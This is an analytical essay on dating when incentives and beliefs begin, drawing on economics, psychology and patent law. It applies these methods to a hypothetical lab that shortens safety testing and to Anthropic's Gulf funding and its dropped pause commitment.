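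*Choosing the Wrong Pond*, a 1996 study by Babcock, Loewenstein and another colleague, covers a rare case in which both sides are organisations. It surveyed representatives of teachers' unions and school districts, who negotiate over pay, and asked which other districts were a relevant comparison. The two sides gave different lists, and Babcock and colleagues report that this self-serving bias was associated with failed negotiations. So the bias can survive in people who negotiate for an institution. But Autor objects that the representatives might have been answering strategically, and that some third factor might have caused both the different lists and the strikes.

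An organisation can also spread a bias to people who have no reason to hold it. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which students played detectives investigating a theft of $100. The researchers told some of them that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were, which substantially affected the interrogators' conclusions. Other people then listened to tapes of the interviews. They judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best, and the interrogators had an expectation instead of a financial stake. But similar arrangements are common in companies. If Pellworth's sales staff choose which test results go into a summary, a safety director with no interest in the phone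 contract can read it fairly and still reach the conclusion that suits the sales staff.

Groups might be expected to cancel out their members' biases, but that depends on whether the members share the incentive. Take a five-person board that decides by majority vote, and suppose, with round figures loosely based on Spamann's students, that a director with a stake in a conclusion has a 50% chance of accepting it and a director without one has a 20% chance. If the directors judge independently:

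- With no stake on the board, the conclusion wins a majority about 6% of the time.
- With one director who has a stake, it wins about 10% of the time.
- With a stake for all five, it wins 50% of the time.

The stake makes a single person 2.5 times as likely to accept, but it makes the whole board more than 8 times as likely to accept. Real directors talk to one another, so their votes are not independent, and a persuasive chairman could make the result better or worse. The calculation is still a reason to ask who made the decision. An observer should worry more about a lab whose decision-makers all own shares than about one whose board includes several people who gain nothing.

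Ambiguous evidence probably strengthens the effect too. McAdams suggests that a fair test of the bias needs realistically complicated facts, because otherwise people have nothing to interpret differently. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 example in which participants heard that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and had to say what another should get for ten. When they had done the ten hours themselves, they asked for $35.24, close to the same hourly rate. When somebody else had, they thought $30.29 was fair. Equal pay per hour and equal pay per person are both defensible principles, and participants could favour whichever benefited them. Whether a model is dangerous, or whether a nonprofit can raise enough money, is much more open to interpretation than the pay question, while a count of faults found in each month of testing is less so.

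Labs also seldom get feedback that might reveal their bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that a litigant could discover his bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than he expected, and that even then he might blame the judges. A lab changes its corporate structure or drops a safety promise once, and no judge later announces the right answer.

Some features of a lab should work in the other direction. A company is large enough to have people whose job or temperament leads them to argue against the profitable view, and a safety team that must write down objections before a decision is doing roughly what the business students did with their lists. Evidence also accumulates over the years, and some of it will be hard to explain away. An investigator who finds a dated memo should therefore look for a document from the same months in which someone at the lab argues for keeping the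 commitment, and check whether the decision-makers replied to it.

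## When an incentive begins

In the experiment on the Texas accident, the researchers chose when each student learned his side. People at a lab seldom learn of an incentive all at once. A finance director starts to worry about cash, somebody guesses which customers might pay, and months later a customer calls. An investigator who wants to know whether a belief came before the incentive has to pick a date from this sequence, and her answer often depends on which date she picks.

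An incentive begins when it could first have influenced the lab's beliefs. In a typical deal, that could be any of seven moments, usually in this order: people at the lab feel they need money, they come to expect it from a particular kind of source, one side approaches the other, talks start, lawyers draft terms, the parties sign, and the lab announces the deal.

### Seven dates for one contract

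In one version of the Pellworth story, the head of testing writes her memo in November 2023, before the phone maker calls. This example adds what the rest of the company was doing and assumes the contract is worth $40 million. The percentages are the chance of winning the contract that a well-informed insider would have given at the time.

| Stage | What happens at Pellworth | Date | Chance of the contract | Does the memo come first? |
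|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need felt | The finance director warns the board that cash will run out at the end of 2024 | April 2023 | No customer in view | No |
| Money expected | The sales director writes a plan that names phone makers as likely customers who will want a new model every quarter | October 2023 | 10% | No |
| Approach | The phone maker calls | February 2024 | 30% | Yes |
| Talks start | The two companies meet | March 2024 | 50% | Yes |
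| Terms drafted | Lawyers exchange a first draft | April 2024 | 75% | Yes |
| Contract signed | Both chief executives sign | May 2024 | 100% | Yes |
| Deal announced | Pellworth issues a press release | June 3, 2024 | 100% | Yes |

The gain an insider could expect was the value of the contract multiplied by the chance of winning it. That gain was $4 million in October, $12 million after the phone call, $20 million when the talks started and the full $40 million in May. Outsiders see the date of the press release, which added nothing to the gain insiders expected.

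The memo passes five of the comparisons and fails two, those involving the cash shortage and the sales plan. A shortage of cash makes many conclusions convenient, from higher prices to a smaller staff, so it pushes only weakly towards the view that late testing finds little. The sales plan is more troubling because it ties money to frequent releases, which six months of testing make harder.

Whether the October date matters also depends on who had read the plan. If the head of testing was in the meeting where the sales director presented it, her memo is open to suspicion, but if she first saw the plan in January, she wrote the memo without knowing that phone makers were potential customers. An investigator would therefore want both the plan and the list of people who received it. The chief executive, who used the memo in June to justify shorter testing, had certainly read the plan in October.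 So even if the head of testing didn't know about the plan when she wrote the memo, it would still be unclear why he found the memo persuasive.

An investigator should report the result for each stage rather than a single verdict. If she has to choose one date, the best is the earliest on which the decision-makers could have connected the money with the belief. At Pellworth, that was October 2023, eight months before the press release.

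### How economists handle anticipation

Economists who study the effects of laws have the same difficulty. They often compare places that adopted a law with places that did not, before and after adoption. If the two groups followed similar trends before the law and diverged after it, the economist credits the difference to the law. This method relies on the assumption of "no anticipation", meaning that people did not change their behaviour early in expectation of the law.

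Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, examined the caps that many American states have placed on punitive damages, the sums that courts award to punish a defendant. Caps lower the financial risk of practising medicine, so they should attract doctors. But the number of doctors per head rose well before states adopted the caps. Economists usually take such a pattern to mean that the change prompted the law, or that something else caused both. Malani and Reif argue that doctors may instead have expected the caps and acted early.

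They write the outcome in a given year, here the supply of doctors, as a sum:

> yₜ = λ₀dₜ + λ₁Eₜ[dₜ₊₁] + λ₂Eₜ[dₜ₊₂] + … + eₜ

In this equation, d is 1 in a year when the law is in force and 0 otherwise. Eₜ is what people expect in year t, each λ measures how strongly the present or expected law affects the outcome, and e covers everything else. With no anticipation, every term between the first and the last would be zero.

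An invented example shows how ignoring anticipation can distort an estimate. Let λⱼ be the effect on this year's outcome of a law being in force j years from now, with λ₀ = 4, λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 1 and the rest zero. Suppose everyone correctly foresees a permanent law. The outcome is then up by 1 two years before adoption, by 3 one year before, and by 7 once the law is in force. An economist who uses the two years before adoption as her baseline compares an average rise of 2 with a rise of 7 and reports an effect of 5. She understates the effect after adoption by 2 and misses the earlier effect altogether.

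In the real data, Malani and Reif estimated that caps raised the supply of doctors by 1.1% if they ignored anticipation and by 1.5% to 2.6% if they allowed for it. They also estimated an effect of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before adoption. The effects before adoption fell close to zero when they used past numbers of doctors to help approximate expectations, and they acknowledge that they have no test that sharply separates anticipation from the usual explanation. The study is better evidence that anticipation can distort a comparison of dates than of how large the distortion usually is.

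A lab whose belief predates its contract may still have been influenced by the money if it expected the contract. Or the belief may have attracted the customer, in which case the money did not create it. A phone maker that wants a new model every quarter, for example, will look for a lab that already thinks six weeks of testing is enough.

Malani and Reif consider anticipation a reasonable diagnosis when people look ahead, can learn what is coming and gain by acting early. Doctors meet all three conditions. Moving a practice is expensive, so a doctor has reason to choose a state whose law will stay favourable. Doctors could also follow the news about tort reform. In the four years before Pennsylvania adopted its cap in January 1997, the state's two largest newspapers published 84 articles that mentioned "tort reform". To find out whether a lab's leaders could have foreseen an offer, an investigator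 can look for similar signs, such as trade reports that phone makers were shopping for AI models.

A belief can shift before an incentive arrives even when nobody gains from the early shift. The students who knew their side, for example, leaned towards it before they had earned anything. A doctor moves ahead of the law because moving later would be expensive, but the head of testing loses nothing by waiting for the contract before she decides that late testing is useless. We could expect her to wait if people chose convenient beliefs as deliberately as they choose where to live, but the students' early shift suggests that they don't.

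Anticipation can also spoil a comparison with other labs. Malani and Reif describe two states whose doctors have similar expectations about a cap, which only one state then adopts. Until it does, the supply of doctors moves the same way in both states, so the comparison doesn't reveal that doctors were already acting on what they expected. Similarly, a rival that competed for the phone contract and lost is a poor control for Pellworth, because its staff may have talked themselves into shorter tests while they still hoped to win.

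Early conduct can even suggest the wrong conclusion. Malani and Reif cite a 2003 study by Lueck and Michael of landowners who expected a law against building where endangered species live. Some killed the animals on their land before the law could protect them, so the law at first had the opposite of its intended effect. A lab that expects a customer to bargain over testing might likewise insist in public on the full six months so that it has something to concede. A document defending the old commitment would therefore not prove that its writer believed in it.

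### When payment follows the act

A contract signed after a lab changes its policy can still be the reason for the change. Campaign donations in American politics raise the same problem. Political action committees (PACs) collect money from an interest group and give it to candidates. A PAC may donate to help elect someone who already agrees with it or to influence how a sitting legislator votes, and an outsider who sees only the donation cannot tell which.

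Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, used the dates of donations to test whether PACs give to influence elections, legislation, or both. A PAC that cares only about who wins should give mostly around elections, while one that also wants to influence legislation should give more when a bill it cares about comes up. According to Magee, in *Why Do Political Action Committees Give Money to Candidates*, Stratmann followed the weekly donations of farm PACs and found that they gave more often and gave more money around votes on farm subsidies. The increase was larger than around primaries but smaller than around the general election. Stratmann concluded that the PACs were trying to influence both elections and votes in Congress.

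The result is about the donors' aims. Legislators might have voted for the subsidies anyway, and they may have timed their requests for money to coincide with the bill, when farm groups were paying attention.

Stratmann also examined how such an exchange could work without a court to enforce it. A PAC that pays first risks the legislator keeping the money and voting the other way, while a legislator who votes first risks not being paid. Stratmann found that PACs timed their donations to stop legislators from going back on the trade. The order of the payment and the vote therefore depends on which side trusts the other and which side is able to wait.

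More recent evidence comes from the sugar industry, which benefits from import quotas and price supports. An amendment to cut these back failed in the House of Representatives by 206 votes to 221 in June 2013, and a similar one failed by 137 to 278 in May 2018. Between the two votes, the industry raised its donations to sitting members by more than 50% after inflation, according to *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2023). The analysis uses the 93 districts whose vote changed between the two amendments, which removes the influence of any constant sympathy for sugar. In the paper's model, a member who received nothing had about a 75% chance of voting for reform, and one who received $15,500 had about a 20% chance.

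Grier and colleagues counted donations received up to the end of the year of the vote. They reason that a donor who is buying a vote need not pay before it is cast. Donations still reduced support for reform when they counted only those from the 12 months before each vote.

The paper calls the effect causal, which is a little strong, because its method cannot remove influences that changed between 2013 and 2018. In 32 of the districts, a newcomer who voted against reform had replaced a member who voted for it, and the industry's donations there rose by about 300%. The industry may have been backing newcomers who already agreed with it. But the result also held among the 53 members who voted both times and changed sides.

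Other researchers have found less evidence that donations change votes. Magee describes a 1997 study by Bronars and Lott of legislators about to retire, whose donations fell sharply but whose votes hardly changed. Bronars and Lott concluded that PACs help to elect legislators who already share their views, rather than changing legislators' views. That is a fair reading, but Spamann's law students also kept leaning towards their side after they had nothing left to win, so a legislator's steady votes after the money stops are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. Magee also reports that Chappell found no significant effect of donations on any of seven issues in 1982, while Stratmann, using the same method in 1991, found a significant effect on eight of ten farm bills.

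The campaign studies give reason to doubt that a lab's incentive begins when it signs a contract. Suppose the phone maker will not sign until Pellworth has released one model after only six weeks of testing. Pellworth shortens its tests in April, releases the model in May and signs in June. The new policy came before the contract, although the customer demanded it, and only the date of the talks would reveal this. The opposite mistake, crediting the incentive for a view the lab already held, is also possible because investors, like PACs, may seek out people who already agree with them.

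### Incentives with no starting date

A standing incentive is one with no clear starting date. An independent lab's constant need for capital is an example, and pressure from rivals is very nearly one. If an incentive existed when the lab opened, it came before any belief that people formed there.

The sequence test cannot show whether an incentive that was present from the start, such as the need for capital, influenced a lab's view. Every lab has needed capital from the beginning, so early records should be no more common where leaders updated on evidence than where they reasoned towards what the need favoured. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and an observer who began at 50% stays there. Pellworth's memo could therefore be evidence that the company did not set its testing rule to suit one customer, even if a general desire for revenue had shaped the memo from its first line.

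A lab's constant need for money cannot by itself explain a change in its view, though critics of AI labs often stop at that explanation. If Pellworth needed cash in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and believed in long tests throughout, the need does not explain why the belief changed in 2024. Something else must have happened, such as new evidence, a new decision-maker, a new source of money or a sharp rise in the amount required. The test applies to those events that have dates.

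A standing incentive can change in size. Anthropic (2025) announced in March 2025 that it had raised $3.5 billion. The National (2026) reported that the company raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. These amounts reflect what investors were willing to offer as well as what the company needed, but a lab that raises almost nineteen times as much money some fourteen months later is not under the same pressure as before. An investigator can roughly date such growth even though the need for money has no start date.

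### Anthropic and Gulf money

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the company was seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar because it needed capital. The case is hard for the sequence test because the company admitted the incentive that an investigator would otherwise have to uncover.

Anthropic's earlier position is less clear than the headlines about a reversal suggest. In March 2024 the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in the company. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns. The Block noted that CNBC's sources were anonymous. CryptoRank added that Anthropic did not plan to object to other state funds, including Mubadala of the UAE, though a single repeated report is weak evidence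 for that. If the report is right, Anthropic never had a rule against Emirati money to abandon.

Anthropic also gave up no new cash by turning away a buyer, because FTX's customers were to receive the proceeds of the sale. The refusal shows that Anthropic was concerned about Saudi Arabia at the time, but it is weak evidence of how the company would weigh that concern against billions of dollars it would receive itself.

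Reporters have described the years before 2025 differently. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) described past opposition to funding from authoritarian regimes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern state funds a source of capital that the company "had previously ignored". Taking the money required a change of view only if Anthropic had opposed it on principle, rather than simply not sought it. The best evidence of a principle is Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states can't overpower them. The argument doesn't mention investors, but a reader could fairly have expected it to count against taking money from autocracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*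 set it beside his new message.

*Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Amodei sent the message to staff over Slack on July 20 and that WIRED obtained it. He acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside. He put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that staying on the frontier without it would be "substantially harder". He also wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from the company's success. He mentioned rivals too, and The American Bazaar quotes him as writing that, "having failed to prevent that dynamic at the collective level", Anthropic was now stuck with it.

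Investment followed within weeks. On July 28, *Anthropic in talks to raise funding at $150 billion valuation* (Sultanli, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report of preliminary talks with investors that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Anthropic aimed to raise between $3 billion and $5 billion. By early September it had raised $13 billion, with the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor. MGX co-led the February 2026 round, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and took part again in May.

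The public record of the seven stages is incomplete. Anthropic has needed capital since at least 2021. By July 20, 2025, when Amodei told the staff he would seek Gulf money, its leaders expected to get it. They had presumably expected it for some time, since a chief executive rarely announces such a plan as soon as he thinks of it. Talks were under way by July 28, but nobody has published the date of the first approach. Amodei's message came before the reported talks and the deal, but this doesn't show that his view changed before the incentive began, because he wrote the message to explain that he wanted the money.

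The belief he gave as his reason could hardly have come before the incentive, because the belief was that Gulf capital would bring a very large benefit, and that benefit is the incentive. He wrote that money influenced the decision, so the order of dates can't tell us anything more about whether it did. He does not seem to have changed his mind about autocrats, since he still counted enriching them as a drawback. He changed either the weight he gave that drawback or his estimate of what avoiding it would require.

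The test is still useful for the beliefs that made the decision easier to accept, because admitting an incentive does not show that it left the rest of the reasoning unaffected. Amodei's claim about the frontier is hard to check. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in March without naming a Gulf fund among its investors, although it said the list was incomplete. That suggests it could raise large sums elsewhere, but it soon wanted much more, and no public evidence shows how much of the $13 billion it could have raised without Qatar.

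The remark about a collective failure is easier to examine. If Anthropic had written in 2024 that it would refuse Gulf money for as long as its rivals did, following them in 2025 would have been consistent. But CNBC reported in 2024 that Anthropic's reason for refusing was national security, and a security risk does not disappear because competitors have accepted it. Perhaps the company thought that refusing alone no longer reduced the risk. That argument is reasonable and resembles the one it made in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause training, but an earlier record of it would make it somewhat more convincing.

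Amodei wrote that Anthropic also wanted to sell its products in the region, and the most suspect belief in the message is his view that this was "pure positive", with possible benefits for health and economic development. He had just conceded that investment from the same governments had serious drawbacks. If a memo from 2023 had weighed the risks of selling AI to Gulf customers and found none, it would answer the suspicion that he had stopped looking for them.

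His candour deserves some credit. A leader who admits he wants the money gives his staff a chance to argue with him about it, which they would not have had if he had claimed to think better of the investors. He also gave the staff limits to hold him to. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic would not build data centres in the region and would enforce its usage policies there.

Those limits and the refusal of Saudi money are now on record. In October 2025, Amodei met MGX about raising more capital, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). *Anthropic in funding talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX, others in Middle East* (2025) reports that on the same tour he and other executives met political and business leaders in Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to strengthen relationships. If Anthropic ever accepts Saudi investment and explains that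 its view of the security risk has changed, an investigator will have its view from March 2024 and can ask for a record of the new view from before the October 2025 meetings.

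## When a belief begins

An opinion is harder to date than a contract because it often forms over months. An investigator must rely on what the person wrote or said, which may be a public statement, a private record from the time, or a later recollection. These deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Grades of evidence

A public, dated statement is the best evidence of when somebody held a view. If Pellworth's head of testing had published an article in November 2023 arguing that six weeks were enough, other people would have copies, and she could not quietly change the wording or the date. But a public statement is weaker evidence that its author believed it, because people write with their audience in mind. A lab can praise six months of testing because customers like to hear it, while most of its engineers consider the last four months a waste.

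Emails, meeting minutes and diary entries tend to be franker, but they rank lower as evidence because outsiders usually see only what somebody has chosen to release. If a person was undecided, a lab can find support for the view it needs even in her notes alone. Suppose she wrote ten notes about testing during 2023, each independently as likely to favour short tests as long ones. The chance that at least one favours short tests is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

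Readers also mistake passing thoughts for beliefs. People use private notes to try out ideas, including some they soon reject. This is one reason the two sides in Elon Musk's lawsuit could interpret the diary of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman so differently.

Vague entries can also mislead. A 2022 entry that reads "Testing is too slow" sounds like early support for shorter tests to someone who knows that Pellworth later cut its tests to six weeks, but the writer may have wanted more staff or faster computers. An investigator can guard against this by showing the entry to someone who has never heard of the cut and asking what its writer wanted. If the answer is "more testers", the entry doesn't show when the belief began.

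An account given after the decision ranks lowest, because the speaker knows by then which date would help. Even a speaker who is trying to be accurate may get the date wrong.

### Why honest people misdate their opinions

Kunda's research suggests that wishes distort memory. Other experiments show that people misremember their old opinions even when they have nothing to gain.

In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman describe asking American high school students for their opinions on about 30 social issues, including busing, the practice of sending children to schools in other neighbourhoods to mix the races. A week or two later, the researchers put students into groups of three who were all for busing or all against it. A fourth member of each group secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite side with prepared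 arguments. Afterwards the students gave their current opinion and tried to recall their original answer. They knew the researchers still had the questionnaires and would check.

The planted student persuaded opponents of busing to become much less opposed and most supporters to turn against it. The opponents then remembered having been far more favourable to busing than they had been, and the supporters, on average, remembered having opposed it all along. A control group, which nobody had tried to persuade, remembered its original answers accurately. According to Nisbett and Wilson's review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), no student reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

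Later studies using other methods found similar results. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams had participants read a one-sided text about whether spanking is an effective punishment. Participants' memories of what they had believed before reading leaned towards what they believed afterwards, which is similar to the busing study's result, though the experiment was not an exact repeat. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) used surveys of the same Americans from 1973 and 1982. The views they recalled in 1982 were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973.

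The error can also go in the other direction. Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who took a study skills course. They later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the course did not improve their grades. People who expect to have changed apparently exaggerate the change. A lab leader who thinks of himself as consistent will therefore tend to date his new view too early, while one who describes his change of view as a lesson learned may exaggerate how naive he used to be.

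A leader's later claim to have held a view before the money arrived is almost useless as evidence of sequence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of leaders who did hold the view beforehand say so, and that 70% of those who didn't sincerely say the same. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, which raises an observer's confidence that the view came first from 50% to 56%. Recollections are more useful for finding documents. If a leader says he began arguing for a change in a particular month, an investigator knows which month's emails to ask for.

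### How patent law dated ideas

For more than a century, American patent lawyers had to establish when inventors first had their ideas. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, while nearly every other country awarded it to the first to apply. When two people claimed the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference. The first to make the invention work normally won, but someone who had thought of it earlier could win if she had worked diligently to finish it.

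Judges therefore needed to define the moment of conception. In 1897, the court in *Mergenthaler v. Scudder* described it as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". An inventor who had only a tentative idea, or had only seen that a problem needed solving, had not yet conceived the invention.

She could not prove the date by her own word either. Courts trace their suspicion of such testimony to the *Barbed Wire Patent* case (1892). Joseph Glidden had patented a barbed fence in 1874. Rivals who wanted to sell similar wire produced witnesses who said they had seen such wire years earlier, some of them at a county fair in Iowa around 1859. The Supreme Court upheld the patent. It distrusted these memories because people forget and make mistakes, and because of their "proneness to recollect things as the party calling them would have them". The witnesses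 were not inventors, but later courts were at least as wary of inventors who testified for themselves.

In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), the appeals court that handles patent cases explained how much support an inventor's testimony needed. No particular kind of document was required. Judges were to weigh all the evidence and decide whether the inventor's story was credible, considering such things as how much time had passed, whether a supporting witness had a stake in the result, how detailed the testimony was and whether anything contradicted it. Only the inventor's testimony needed corroboration, because judges could see what a drawing showed.

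In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), the same court had said that two colleagues' reading of an inventor's notebook pages proved that the pages existed by a certain date, but not that what he had written on them was true. The same distinction applies to Pellworth's memo. The company's email server, or a colleague who received the memo and gains nothing from the phone contract, could establish that it existed in November 2023. That would not show that the head of testing meant what she wrote. Evidence that she acted on it would help, for instance if she had moved staff off the late tests that winter.

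Congress eventually stopped trying to date when an inventor conceived an invention. Under the America Invents Act of 2011, patent applications filed from March 16, 2013 compete mainly on their filing dates, which are on record. An observer of AI labs could adopt a similar rule and count only views that a lab published before the incentive arrived. The rule would be easy to apply, but it would be unfair to the head of testing if she formed her view in September and wrote nothing down until after the phone call. That kind of unfairness is tolerable in patent law because the patent has to go to somebody, but an observer judging a lab's honesty can leave the question open.

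Labs could also game such a rule more easily than inventors can. A patent application must describe the invention well enough for others to make it, so a hint isn't enough to claim an idea. A lab could publish vague remarks on both sides of every question and later cite whichever were convenient.

### Whose belief counts

Even a perfectly dated memo shows only what its writer thought. Suppose eight senior people at Pellworth have opinions about testing. Since 2022, three have thought six weeks is enough and five have wanted the full six months. After the phone maker calls, the chief executive, who has never thought much about it, asks one of the three to write a new policy. None of the eight has changed their mind, and all three have old memos to prove it, but the contract still decided which view became policy.

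This objection is serious because it applies even when every document is authentic and every person is sincere. People at a large lab already hold many different views, and an incentive can determine which of them the lab adopts without creating a new one.

The best reply is to date when the view prevailed as well as when it began. The chief executive came to believe that his three colleagues were right after the call. An investigator can ask when Pellworth last rejected the six-week view, and what changed between then and its acceptance. If new test results had arrived, the evidence may have persuaded him. If only the phone maker was new, the contract is the better explanation. Appointments, minutes and any written answer to the five who disagreed can help establish this.

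Even if this reply is right, the old memos show that Pellworth did not make up its reasons to suit the customer, so those reasons are worth judging on their merits. But the memos can't explain why the same reasons persuaded Pellworth in 2024 and not in 2022.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's staff disagreed about its promise to stop training long before the company dropped it in February 2026, and enough of the argument was public that parts of it can be dated. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, promised in bold type that Anthropic would pause training whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A footnote added that the company could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' dangerous models. As GovAI notes, the only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless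 developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to reversing that footnote. Its main reason is that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so no particular event marks the start of the new belief.

People at Anthropic have explained the change differently. Besides pointing to competitors, Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, mainly attributes the change to flaws in the old policy's design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he denies that it came from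 a recent realisation that strong regulation was unlikely, which he calls old news. He adds in a footnote that colleagues tell different stories because they understood the policy's goals differently when Anthropic adopted it, and that he believes both his account and the leadership's are honest. They may well be, but honest people can misremember their earlier views, as the students did about busing.

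Karnofsky criticises the old policy because it could have forced Anthropic into a pause that might last years. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next danger thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required Anthropic to protect its models from government-backed hackers, and he saw no way to do that in time without such a pause. He also thinks pausing alone would have persuaded nobody, because more than nine months of work on the biological risk, including a randomised trial, had not produced compelling evidence that it was high. He argues that Anthropic would have looked as if it were crying wolf.

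He also admits that it could have been "extremely damaging to the company" to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. The new policy removes that pressure by removing the penalty, which should make honest risk assessment easier. But the potential damage also made it convenient to believe that the penalty was a mistake.

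Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time, and *Time* reported that the company had decided on the overhaul in recent months. The record from before the announcement is better than for most changes of view at a lab. It includes material from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023. It also includes *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

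| Date | Record | Kind of evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version of the policy | Public statement | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2023 | METR's post introducing such policies | Public statement | A company may continue if others rush ahead, on strict conditions |
| October 2024 | Second version | Public statement | Anthropic keeps the commitment but may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
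| February 2025 | Karnofsky starts to push for a third version | Retrospective account from February 2026 | His case for change is a year old when the policy changes |
| July 25 and 28, 2025 | Interview with 80,000 Hours | Recording made at the time | Karnofsky wants to drop unilateral pauses |
| February 24, 2026 | Third version | Public statement | The promise to pause is gone |

The interview is the strongest evidence of Karnofsky's own view. He said that "we do need to get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff", and that he wanted ambitious but achievable targets and vaguer commitments. The new policy closely matches what he described, so connecting the two doesn't require reading a later decision into an old remark. He also objected to more than the text of the policy, saying it would be wrong for Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier if others were going ahead.

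The recording does not predate the incentive, though, because it came days after Amodei's message to staff about Gulf money. Karnofsky also had a personal stake. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's holding in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky said he had never cared much about money but did not expect listeners to believe him. He called the worry about bias "totally legitimate", but in the bargaining experiments, knowing about the bias did not remove it.

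The more important evidence is older. METR's 2023 post gives considerable support to Karnofsky's statement to 80,000 Hours that a unilateral pause "was never the intent" of such policies. The passage he quotes allowed a company to keep scaling if others' conduct was dangerous enough. But the company first had to have "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", and it had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In the interview, Karnofsky remembered the escape clause as applying when competitors went ahead with equally capable models and equally poor protections, so long as the company met other criteria and was open about it. His summary is fair for a conversation, but it is more permissive than the text and closer to what he wanted in 2025.

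METR's post also shows what its authors intended, not what Anthropic promised. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic in 2023, and the company's first exception was much narrower than METR's. The second version widened it, but Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the company as keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The exception also covered only a lab following a rival across a threshold. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross first. An early statement that a lab may follow a rival therefore does not document the belief that it may go first.

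Some Anthropic staff had read the promise strictly. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. He has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. His count relies on memory, so it is weaker evidence than Hubinger's comment, which was written at the time.

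Anthropic therefore had at least two views of its promise, and the permissive one became policy. The strict view last visibly prevailed in October 2024. Between then and February 2026, the company learned from the biological tests how hard it is to prove danger, and it put someone in charge of revising the policy who had never thought a unilateral pause was the point. The political climate in Washington also became less friendly to regulation. Meanwhile, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion on February 12, 2026, when it raised $30 billion, twelve days before it dropped the promise.

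Those investors put in their $30 billion while the promise still stood, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had to abandon it to get that money. But they may have expected the change, or never believed that the company would stop. What Anthropic stood to lose by keeping the promise is a more plausible influence than any single funding round. The potential loss grew as the thresholds came nearer, and Anthropic's leaders saw it coming early. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. That was four months before Karnofsky says he began to push, and nine months before the recorded interview.

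The 2025 funding is unlikely to have created Karnofsky's general opposition to lone pauses, since he had helped put that opposition in writing in 2023. But the record does not show that he reached his firmer conclusion, that Anthropic should drop the promise altogether, before the company faced the prospect of having to keep it. There is no comparable public record for Amodei, Kaplan and the board, who had the power to decide. Drafts from February 2025 and the board's minutes would help, as would employees' objections, since Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the new public goals would be as powerful as the old commitments.

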